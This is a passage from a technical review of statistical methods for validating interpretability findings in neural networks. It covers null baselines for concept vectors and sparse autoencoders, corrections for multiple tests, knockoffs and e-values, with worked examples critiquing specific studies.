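*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter method called RCAV. It shuffles the labels on the concept images, trains a new vector on the shuffled labels, and computes that vector's score, repeating the process 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from neutral as the real one. To compute a score, RCAV takes a full step along the vector and checks whether the predicted probability of the class rises, whereas TCAV uses the gradient.

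The check for false positives paired colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks, because these concepts and classes seemed unrelated. Every pair was significant under the t-test, with or without a correction for multiple tests. Under RCAV, 5% of the colour tests and 13% of the texture tests were significant before correction, and none were significant after it.

Pfau and colleagues explain that scores from shuffled labels do not follow a normal curve and that the t-test underestimates their variance. For example, if the network is linear after a layer near the output, a step in a fixed direction at that layer changes the class score by the same amount on every image, so a random direction gets a TCAV score of either 0 or 1. The average over random directions may well be 0.5, but any one of them can easily score 1.

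They also tried each test with each score, on the texture controls and without correction:

| Test | False positives with RCAV's score | False positives with TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Changing the test alone therefore did not fix TCAV. Random vectors were also an easier baseline to beat than vectors trained on shuffled labels. This is probably because a vector trained on shuffled labels still comes from real activations, so it points in directions along which the activations vary, while most of a uniformly random vector lies in directions that the network hardly uses.

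These results rest on only two pairings of a concept family with a class. The percentages are consistent with 20 colour tests (four colours at five layers) and 15 texture tests (three textures at five layers), so 13% would be two tests out of 15. Even if all 35 tests were independent, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. The right answers for these controls are also unknown. GoogLeNet, the classifier in this experiment, may use texture to recognise sharks, in which case some of the 60% may be correct. Pfau and colleagues considered testing an untrained model, where the answer is known, but doubted that the result would carry over to trained ones. The evidence against the t-test is still strong, because a test that accepts every concept can't distinguish the concepts a model uses from those it doesn't.

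### Scores that more data does not settle

TCAV scores can also change from one run to the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a researcher may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and reach different conclusions about the same concept. They proved that the variance of the concept activation vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. But the variance of the TCAV score may not fall at all if the true sensitivity is zero for some inputs. Averaging the score over *s* independent runs divides its variance by *s*.

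The problem comes from counting signs. If a concept has no effect on an image, the estimated sensitivity is a small positive or negative number, and more data makes the number smaller without making its sign any less random. In May 2026, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, proposed replacing each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

vote = Φ(S(x) / τ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity due to sampling, and Φ is the normal-curve area used earlier for AUROC. A sensitivity that is close to zero relative to its noise gives a vote near one half. If the noise is normal and all true sensitivities are equally likely beforehand, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Schnoor and colleagues also recommend using all the images to train one vector, because splitting them among many runs makes each vector noisier.

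Graded votes help but don't remove the problem. For a concept with exactly no effect, the calibrated vote is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, however many images the researcher collects. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a coin flip. If the true sensitivity is even slightly positive, the vote approaches 1 as the researcher collects more images. The score therefore measures confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size, so the researcher still needs to compare the size of the effect with that of other concepts.

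### Features in untrained networks

Shuffled labels can't show whether training had anything to do with a match. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
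- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so that the input carried no information about the text.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 features and then judged whether marked tokens fitted an explanation (the fuzzing test). On the largest model, the AUROC was about the same for the trained and randomised versions across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, and earlier work on one-layer models had found a clear gap. The test therefore doesn't fail to separate trained from randomised models in every case,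 but it fails worst at the sizes closest to the models people want to audit.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure in the text. Suppose that an input vector is a sum of a few directions, *x* = D*z*, where most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives W*x* = (WD)*z*. The directions change, but the same few entries of *z* are active, so an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, small random networks even made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether preserving or adding sparsity matters more in the full-sized models.

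An explanation of a feature in a random network can be accurate. If the feature fires only on "Paris", it detects "Paris", but it would be wrong to claim that the network learned to represent Paris.

Average scores can also hide real differences. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if a feature fires on only one token. In the trained models, it rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower, and features did not become more complex with depth. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since the noise control also had high entropy, but it revealed a difference that the explanation scores missed. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing from training.

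*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar comparisons for probes trained on a layer's activations. On 1,000 film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the tokens.

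A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. This time the random copies kept their trained embeddings, so the comparison isolated what the later layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and in the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null distribution. Results vary so little across random copies that even a small improvement can be highly significant, so reporting the size of the improvement, as the paper advises, is as important as the test.

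### SAEs with random parts

A trained network may contain real features that an SAE fails to find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for this in February by preventing SAEs from learning properly. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They compared fully trained SAEs with three handicapped versions:

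- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at random values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide when features fire stay random, and only their thresholds and the decoder learn.

The SAEs had 73,728 features each and were trained on 500 million tokens of activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE and used each description to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. With BatchTopK, a common type of SAE, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The abstract gives 0.87 for the handicapped versions, without specifying which.

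The other tests were sparse probing and causal editing. In sparse probing, the researchers pick the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measure how accurately it classifies them. In causal editing, they swap feature values between, say, Paris and Tokyo, and check whether the model changes the city's country but not its language. For BatchTopK, the results were:

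| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline result compares the trained SAE with whichever handicapped version did best on each test. The best handicapped version scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while the trained SAE scored 0.72 on both. Since guessing gets 0.5 on probing, random directions achieved about 86% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. A researcher who found a feature with a probing accuracy of 0.69 would therefore have little reason to attribute that accuracy to the directions the SAE had learned.

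However, no single handicapped version matched the trained SAE on every measure. The editing score averages how often the target changes and how often the rest stays the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore poor. At a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51, so a tie there can't show whether they learned real features.

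The soft-frozen SAE, which came closest overall, is also less random than its name suggests, because its encoder learns freely. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a learned similarity of only 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of the performance remained, but it still didn't come from purely random directions.

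Training made a measurable difference. With three training runs per setting, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

Their synthetic experiment gives more direct evidence of failure, because the true directions were known. They built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some directions were active much more often than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200.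 TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its handicapped versions were again competitive.

Almost all the directions that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so counting the missed directions overstates how much of the data the SAEs missed. But the count is more relevant to an auditor looking for something rare, such as deception. Unlike real concepts, the artificial directions occurred independently of one another.

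### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" spots in its brain using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, uses "dead salmon" to mean any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In its simplest example, some activations of a BERT with random weights correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests would remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon, but not the probe results above, where the effects were large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network.

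The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should state which questions about the network the explanation is meant to answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measure error. They should also report how much error remains, how uncertain the estimate is, and which alternatives the explanation beats. For a component's label, this means stating the inputs, the candidate concepts, the score, a margin of error and a null.

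Beating a null is not always enough to establish an explanation, because several explanations may fit equally well. Suppose that a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" both predict the network's normal output perfectly, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which is evidence against the explanation that only B matters. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until researchers have such evidence. Two labels for a concept can also fit equally well. If every Monarch in a dataset sits on milkweed, and milkweed appears nowhere else, the data can't show whether "Monarch" or "milkweed" is the right label.

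Many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. The paper makes this point in reply to the objection that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. A null also matters to someone who cares only about practical usefulness, because a tool can appear useful on a benchmark that a random version would pass too. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which is sensible as long as nobody later presents the hypotheses as findings.

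The paper argues convincingly that researchers need to state their null, but it overstates what testing against one achieves. It says that no dead salmon can remain after a test against fully randomised networks, but a test at the 0.05 level still passes up to 5% of random networks, and more if the researcher tries several analyses and reports the best. Researchers can also choose a null that is easy to beat. The paper requires them to name the null so that readers can judge whether it suits the claim.

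Null comparisons rarely take enough compute to justify leaving them out. Shuffling labels or rotating a layer's activations takes at most one extra pass through the network, and 20 null examples are enough to reach p < 0.05. Random-dictionary baselines take more compute, since each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU. But a laboratory needs to train these baselines only once for each SAE design and layer, not once for each feature it labels.

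## Correcting for the number of features and concepts searched

Twenty null examples are enough only when a researcher chooses one component and one concept in advance, but most published matches come from a search. Suppose a researcher tests all 32,768 features of an SAE for an association with deception and reports every feature with a p-value below 0.05. About 5% of the unrelated features will pass by chance. If 20 features are actually associated with deception and the test detects 18 of them, the list will contain those 18 and about 1,640 false discoveries, so only about 1% of the reported features will be correct.

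The cause is the rarity of real features, just as a detector's firings are mostly wrong when its concept is rare.

### Counting the tests

Statisticians use the term "family" for the set of tests that a correction must cover. It includes every test that could have produced the reported claim, even those the researcher never mentions. InterPLM's search covered 10,240 features and 433 concepts at each of six layers, with five activation thresholds for every pair. That makes about 133 million comparisons (10,240 × 433 × 6 × 5), and a paper that reported one striking match from such a search would need to correct for all of them.

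The score needed for significance rises slowly as the number of tests grows. Under a normal approximation, a single one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires a score 1.6 standard errors above chance. Correcting for 32,768 tests raises this threshold to 4.7 standard errors, and correcting for 133 million raises it to 6.2.

The correction should also include abandoned tests, such as those that used a second wording of the concept or an SAE that gave uninteresting results, though these are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Psychologists had this problem during their replication crisis, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that one of the reforms they adopted was pre-registration, which means writing down the hypotheses and the analysis before seeing the data. The family of tests to correct for can also be very small. Someone who reads about a deception feature and checks only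 that feature on new transcripts is running one test, however many its discoverers ran.

Splitting a search into several families of tests and correcting each one separately weakens the correction. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features for several language tasks and corrected for multiple tests within each task. With eleven independent tasks, a level of 0.05 for each and no real features in any of them, the chance of at least one false selection would be 43%.

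Searches also need more null examples. To get a p-value from shuffled labels that is still 0.05 or less after correcting for 32,768 tests, the researcher needs at least 655,359 shuffles. It takes less computation to repeat the whole search on each shuffle and record only its best score. If the real search's best score beats the best score from each of 19 shuffles, its p-value is 0.05, already corrected for every feature, concept and threshold tried.

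### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose that ten tests give the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
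| 8 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Without correction, six tests pass at 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a p-value must be at most 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 to pass, and two of the ten do. The chance of at least one false discovery among the ten tests is then at most 5%, by the union bound.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of discoveries that are false:

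1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank *k* its own cutoff, *k* × 0.05 / 10.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its cutoff. Here it is the fifth, since 0.021 is below 0.025, while 0.04 is above 0.030 and all later ones miss too.
4. Declare that test and every test ranked above it a discovery. Five pass.

The cutoff rises with rank because a longer list can contain more false discoveries without exceeding the same percentage. In the search for deception features, if the 18 detectable features have very small p-values, the final cutoff is about 19 × 0.05 / 32,768, or 0.00003. The procedure then selects all 18 and about one unrelated feature, compared with 1,640 unrelated features before.

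*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of automatic edits to prompts, recommends the procedure for exploratory work because it finds more than Bonferroni does. Bonferroni is better when a single false discovery would be harmful, such as when an auditor plans to rely on one feature.

Benjamini–Hochberg can also leave one concept with a high error rate, because it limits the share of false discoveries only across the whole search. At a 5% limit, a search that finds 950 real features for common words can accept 50 false ones, and all 50 could be features labelled for deception. A researcher who mainly cares about deception should run the procedure on the deception tests alone.

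### Correlated features

SAE features often fire on the same inputs, so their tests are correlated. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any correlation, but it can be stricter than necessary. A hundred features that fire on exactly the same texts amount to one test, yet the correction still divides the significance threshold by a hundred.

The standard proofs for Benjamini–Hochberg cover independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. For any other dependence, a safe version divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where *m* is the number of tests. The divisor is 2.9 for ten tests and about 11 for 32,768. Dividing the cutoffs in the example above by 2.9 would leave two discoveries.

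Even when the guarantee holds, the FDR is an average over many repetitions of a study. If 50 features respond to the same word, a chance link between that word and the label produces 50 false discoveries at once. Most studies would then have few false discoveries, but an unlucky one would have dozens.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) is a small audit of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, in which many significant features had a shared cause. The model had to complete 300 sentences about one person handing an object to another by giving the recipient's name. The researchers tested 24,576 SAE features for a difference between the 61 failures and the 239 successes. They planned to read every significant feature by hand, so they used Holm's correction, which has the same guarantee as Bonferroni but relaxes the cutoff slightly after each discovery.

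The correction left 146 features. The strongest was labeled "cryptographic keys", and it fired almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that object and on 19 of the other 255. The association between the feature and failure was therefore real, and correction for multiple tests, which protects against chance findings, did not remove it. But any feature that responded to "the keys" would have shown the same association. The top ten features had nearly equal effect sizes (Cohen's *d* from 2.66 to 2.93), as one would expect if several of them were responding to that phrase.

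### Why the best score shrinks

The feature with the highest score in a search usually scores well partly because it tracks the concept and partly by chance. Its score tends to fall on new data because the contribution from chance does not carry over.

Suppose a dataset has 50 examples of a concept among many thousands of other inputs. If 32,768 directions are unrelated to the concept and their scores vary independently, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.67 on this dataset and about 0.5 on new data. The top score among real matches also drops on new data. If 100 components all have a true AUROC of 0.70, the best will score about 0.79 on the first dataset and about 0.70 on the next.

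When many candidates score nearly the same, the one that ranks first can also change from run to run. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated their audit with five random seeds, each generating its own set of sentences. GPT-2 failed on 75 to 93% of the sentences about keys in every run, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first in only one.

The usual remedy is to search on one part of the data and report scores from another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of the data to train SAEs, 20% to choose a concept for each feature, and the last 20% to test whether the feature affected the model's predictions for that concept. Guo and colleagues chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured their effects using another 1,755.

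Holding out data reduces statistical power less than one might expect. Suppose a researcher searches 32,768 features on half of the data and tests the best 20 on the other half. The second stage needs a correction for only 20 tests, so its two-sided cutoff is 3.0 standard errors instead of 4.8, but the standard errors are 1.4 times larger because there is half as much data. A feature that reaches the second stage therefore needs an effect about 11% smaller than it would have needed if all 32,768 had been tested on all the data.

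The held-out half has to stay unused until the end. If the researcher looks at it, changes the candidates and tests again, the held-out half has become part of the search. A random split also keeps the dataset's peculiarities in both halves. Half of the GPT-2 sentences about keys would have been in the held-out data, so the "cryptographic keys" feature would have passed again.

### Screening random directions

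Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, proposed searching for concepts the way geneticists search for genes linked to a disease. TCAV needs a set of images for each concept, but they wanted to find directions that matter to a network's decisions before anyone had named a concept. They therefore drew random directions and screened them with false discovery rate (FDR) control.

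The first version computes a p-value for each candidate direction by comparing its TCAV score with those of other random directions, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This can't work as a discovery method because the candidates and the comparison directions come from the same random draw, so the null hypothesis is true for every candidate and any that passes does so by chance.

Janik and Sankaran moved to a second version for other reasons. Each candidate needed its own set of comparison directions, which took too much compute, and some directions raised the class score on every input, which made the TCAV score uninformative. The second version measures how much a direction's effect on the class probability varies across inputs, and uses the local false discovery rate:

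local FDR at score *t* = expected number of null directions near *t* / observed number of directions near *t*

The local false discovery rate (FDR) method estimates the null distribution from the bulk of the scores, assuming that most directions are uninteresting. If we would expect two directions near some high score under the null distribution but observe 40, the local FDR there is 5%.

One test used a toy network with 20 hidden units that sorted points in a square into three classes: a disc in the middle, the area above and the area below. Out of 500 random directions screened, the ones selected for the upper and lower classes, which meet along a horizontal line, were mostly vertical. The directions selected for the disc pointed many ways. Both results make sense because these directions cross the class boundaries.

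A selected direction is unusual compared with most random directions, but that alone does not show that it represents anything. The screen produces unlabeled candidates, and any label added later needs its own test on new data.

### A test for "grandmother cells"

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept, such as one's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Their tables described emergency department patients, and the concepts were diagnosis codes.

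For each of the model's 2,304 neurons and each code, they measured how much information the neuron's activity carried about the code. They turned this into two scores:

surprisal = −ln(share of neurons that carry at least as much information about the code)

selectivity = surprisal for this code / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all codes

The null hypothesis is that there is no preference, in either direction, between any neuron and any code. If a neuron's rankings for different codes are independent, the p-value for selectivity is (1 − selectivity)^(C − 1), where C is the number of codes. Knauer and Rodner take the smaller of the p-values for surprisal and selectivity and multiply it by 2 × N × C, where N is the number of neurons. This is a Bonferroni correction for testing two scores on every pair of neuron and code.

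They reported the neuron with the best combination of the two scores for each of four prediction tasks:

| Task | Diagnosis code | Selectivity | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 |

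They concluded that some neurons are moderately selective, but that none is a grandmother cell because selectivity never exceeded 0.73.

Surprisal can't contribute to these p-values, because even the top neuron for a code has a surprisal p-value of 1/N, and multiplying that by 2NC gives 2C, which is always more than 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides significance.

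The selectivity result is better explained by the intensive care neuron carrying unusually little information about nearly all the other codes than by a preference for one code. Its surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations means that it ranked fifth of 2,304 neurons for that code. Dividing 6.13 by 0.73 gives a total surprisal of 8.4, which leaves only 2.3 for all the other codes. The published p-value implies about 20 codes, so the other 19 average 0.12, compared with an expected average of 1 under the null. A surprisal of 0.12 means that 89% of neurons carry at least as much information about a code.

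A neuron whose activity hardly varies would rank low for most codes, which would break the assumption that rankings are independent. One high rank by chance for a rare code would then be enough to give the neuron a high selectivity. Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumption as a limitation. Checking the p-values against shuffled diagnosis codes, while keeping each patient's codes together, would show how much violating it affects them.

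The correction also covers only one task and one set of codes. The codes come in three levels of detail, and the implied number of codes matches only the broadest. If the researchers searched all three levels for all four tasks, the p-values should be multiplied by a further 12. The intensive care neuron would easily remain significant, but the hospitalisation neuron's p-value would rise to 0.07.

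### Knockoffs

The corrections so far treat each feature separately, so ten copies of one real feature count as ten discoveries. The knockoff method tests whether a feature helps to predict the label when all the other features are already available. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it in November 2025 to an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M:

1. Record the SAE's activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and keep the 512 most active of its 32,768 features.
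2. For each feature, generate a knockoff, an artificial feature that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without using the labels.
3. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 512 features and all 512 knockoffs.
4. For each feature, compute W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
5. Find the smallest cutoff *t* for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

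and select every feature with W of at least *t*.

A feature that adds nothing is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of large negative values of W is an estimate of how many large positive values are false. The target FDR is *q*. This version, called knockoff+, adds 1 to the numerator to make the guarantee exact.

With *q* at 0.1, Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 features. The rule allows this only if at most 11 features scored below their knockoffs by at least the cutoff, since (1 + 11) / 129 = 0.093, and a twelfth would raise the ratio to 0.101.

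Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow, because FDR control limits false discoveries, not misses. A feature that tracks sentiment well can also go unselected because another feature carries the same information. When features are strongly correlated, the method has to make each knockoff almost identical to its original, which makes it harder for a real feature to score higher than its knockoff. Enkhbayar's figures suggest some misses. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. If useless features are equally likely to fall on either side, at most about 360 of the 512 are useless. That leaves at least about 150 useful features, more than the 128 or so that make up 25%. Neither percentage applies to the rest of the SAE, because the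 512 features were its most active.

Useless features should have a negative W about half the time, and the method uses these negative values to estimate its errors. But Enkhbayar treats features with strongly negative W as misleading.

The other evidence in the paper is weaker than it looks, because Enkhbayar used W to select the features, so the selected features had to differ from the rest in W. Their average W was 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rest, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.79 between the groups. Selecting the top quarter of random numbers from a normal distribution gives a ratio of about 2 and a Cohen's *d* of about 2.7.

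The classifier was right on 77.4% of the sentences it was trained on. The paper attributes this figure to all 1,024 inputs in one place and to the selected features alone in another. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 sentences, an ordinary linear classifier would be right on about 72% of its training sentences even if every input were noise. Accuracy on new sentences would have been much more informative.

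The guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its knockoff leave the statistical pattern of the data unchanged. Enkhbayar generated knockoffs from a normal distribution, which has no spike at zero. The feature with the third-highest W fires on 5.2% of sentences and is zero on the rest, while its knockoff is nonzero on every sentence, so the two are easy to tell apart. The harm may be limited, because the classifier's coefficients depend mostly on averages and correlations, which the knockoffs do imitate. But Enkhbayar doesn't test this, and claims to make no assumption of normality despite relying on a normal approximation. Running the whole method on shuffled labels, where every selection is false, would be a simple check.

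Even with perfect knockoffs, we could not conclude that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The 10% limit applies to the average share of false discoveries over repeated studies, and the share in this study could be higher.

### E-values and repeated checking

Researchers often check their results as data arrive and stop when a feature becomes significant. With ordinary p-values, this raises the false positive rate. Testing at the 0.05 level after each of ten equal batches of data raises it from 5% to about 19%.

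E-values allow this kind of checking. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains it through betting. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the null on each new observation. If the null is true, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the gambler decides to stop. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject the null at the 0.05 level.

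For example, suppose a researcher predicts that ablating a feature will hurt the model's answers more often than ablating a control feature. On each prompt, the researcher multiplies the e-value by 1.5 if ablating the feature does more harm and by 0.5 if ablating the control does. If both are equally likely to do more harm, the average multiplier is 1. If ablating the feature does more harm on 16 of 20 prompts, the e-value is 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 41, and the researcher can stop.

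The e-BH procedure adapts Benjamini–Hochberg to e-values. It sorts *K* e-values from largest to smallest and finds the last rank *k* at which the e-value is at least K / (0.05 × k). The feature at that rank and every feature above it are discoveries. Unlike ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg, e-BH needs no adjustment for correlated tests.

Khera built e-values from ablations of SAE features in GPT-2 small (*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, poster at ICML's *Hypothesis Testing Workshop*, 2026). The task was again to name the recipient in a sentence about two people. Of 89 candidate features, e-BH selected six at the 0.05 level, so each had an e-value of at least 89 / (0.05 × 6) = 297. In the betting example, the e-value of a feature that does more harm on 80% of prompts would reach 297 after about 31 prompts. Five of the six features already had published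 interpretations that fit the task. On a synthetic task with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs and found features with large effects more often than features with small ones.

Knockoffs from a normal distribution selected none of the 89 features on the same data. This is weak evidence against knockoffs, because the numerator in the knockoff+ rule is always at least 1, so at a level of 0.05 the method must select either no features or at least 1 / 0.05 = 20. If only six features were real, it would almost certainly select none, even with perfect knockoffs. At Enkhbayar's level of 0.1 the minimum is 10. The two methods also test different claims. Knockoffs test whether a feature helps to predict the label beyond what the other features predict, while the other method tests whether it affects the model's answer, and either can be true without the other.

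The guarantee for the six features accounts for a search among 89 candidates. It would be weaker if the researcher had used the same prompts to choose those 89 from the thousands of features in the SAE.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a related tool, the confidence sequence, to put a margin of error around the measured effect of an intervention. The margin stays valid if researchers check it repeatedly, and even if they choose new test cases based on earlier results, for example to look for counterexamples.

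### Significant after correction, but still weak

As the concept induction tests showed, a weak association can be significant in a large sample. It can also remain significant after a strict correction. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 texts contain a concept, and a feature has an AUROC of 0.55, or a Cliff's delta of 0.1. By the Mann–Whitney formula, its AUROC is 5.4 standard errors above chance, which gives a p-value of 0.00000005. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 32,768 to give 0.002, which is still significant. But under the bell-curve model, the feature's d-prime is only 0.18. At the midpoint threshold, it would fire on 535 of the 1,000 texts with the concept and about 46,000 of the others. Its precision would be 1.15%, compared with 1% for choosing texts at random.

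Collecting more data makes a test with Bonferroni correction more likely to select neurons that a treatment barely affects. In *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) used SAEs to find out what a treatment changes in a scientific experiment, such as the behaviour of ants. They proved that as the sample grows, the corrected test eventually selects every neuron that the treatment affects at all. This happens because the test statistic for a fixed effect grows with the square root of the sample size, while the cutoff depends only on the number of tests and rises very slowly as that number increases.

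In the simulation, one neuron carries the whole treatment effect and each of the others picks up 1% of it. If there are 32,768 neurons and the treatment shifts the main one by one standard deviation, about half of the others would pass a Bonferroni-corrected test at a sample size of 925,000, which is large for an experiment on ants but small for a language model, where the samples are tokens.

One remedy is to select the neuron with the largest significant effect, group the data by that neuron's activity, and test the other neurons again within each group, repeating the process until no other neuron is significant. Neurons that seemed significant only because they correlate with the selected one should drop out. If two neurons are nearly identical, though, the method may keep whichever happened to score higher.

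Reporting the size of an effect separately from its significance also helps. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues compared groups of related neurons with random groups, applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05, and published a separate measure of the average difference. The significance tests and the average difference sometimes gave different results. The groups of related neurons were more likely than random ones to be especially important to the network's performance, but not always more important on average.

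A researcher can also build the minimum effect into the null hypothesis by testing whether the AUROC exceeds 0.8 instead of 0.5. A small p-value is then evidence that the feature separates the inputs well. With 1,000 positive texts and a correction for 32,768 features, a feature would need a measured AUROC of about 0.83 to pass. More data would bring that threshold closer to 0.8 but never below it.

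## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A feature that still separates inputs well after all these corrections is a good detector, but the model may not use it. That doesn't matter for some purposes, such as flagging suspicious transcripts. A causal test is necessary when someone claims that the model relies on the feature or plans to change the model's behaviour through it.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found that one SAE feature in the language model Qwen3.6-27B distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. The AUROC is enough to judge the feature as a detector, but Vicentino needed a separate causal test to find out whether the feature could help calibrate the model's hallucinations.

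### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

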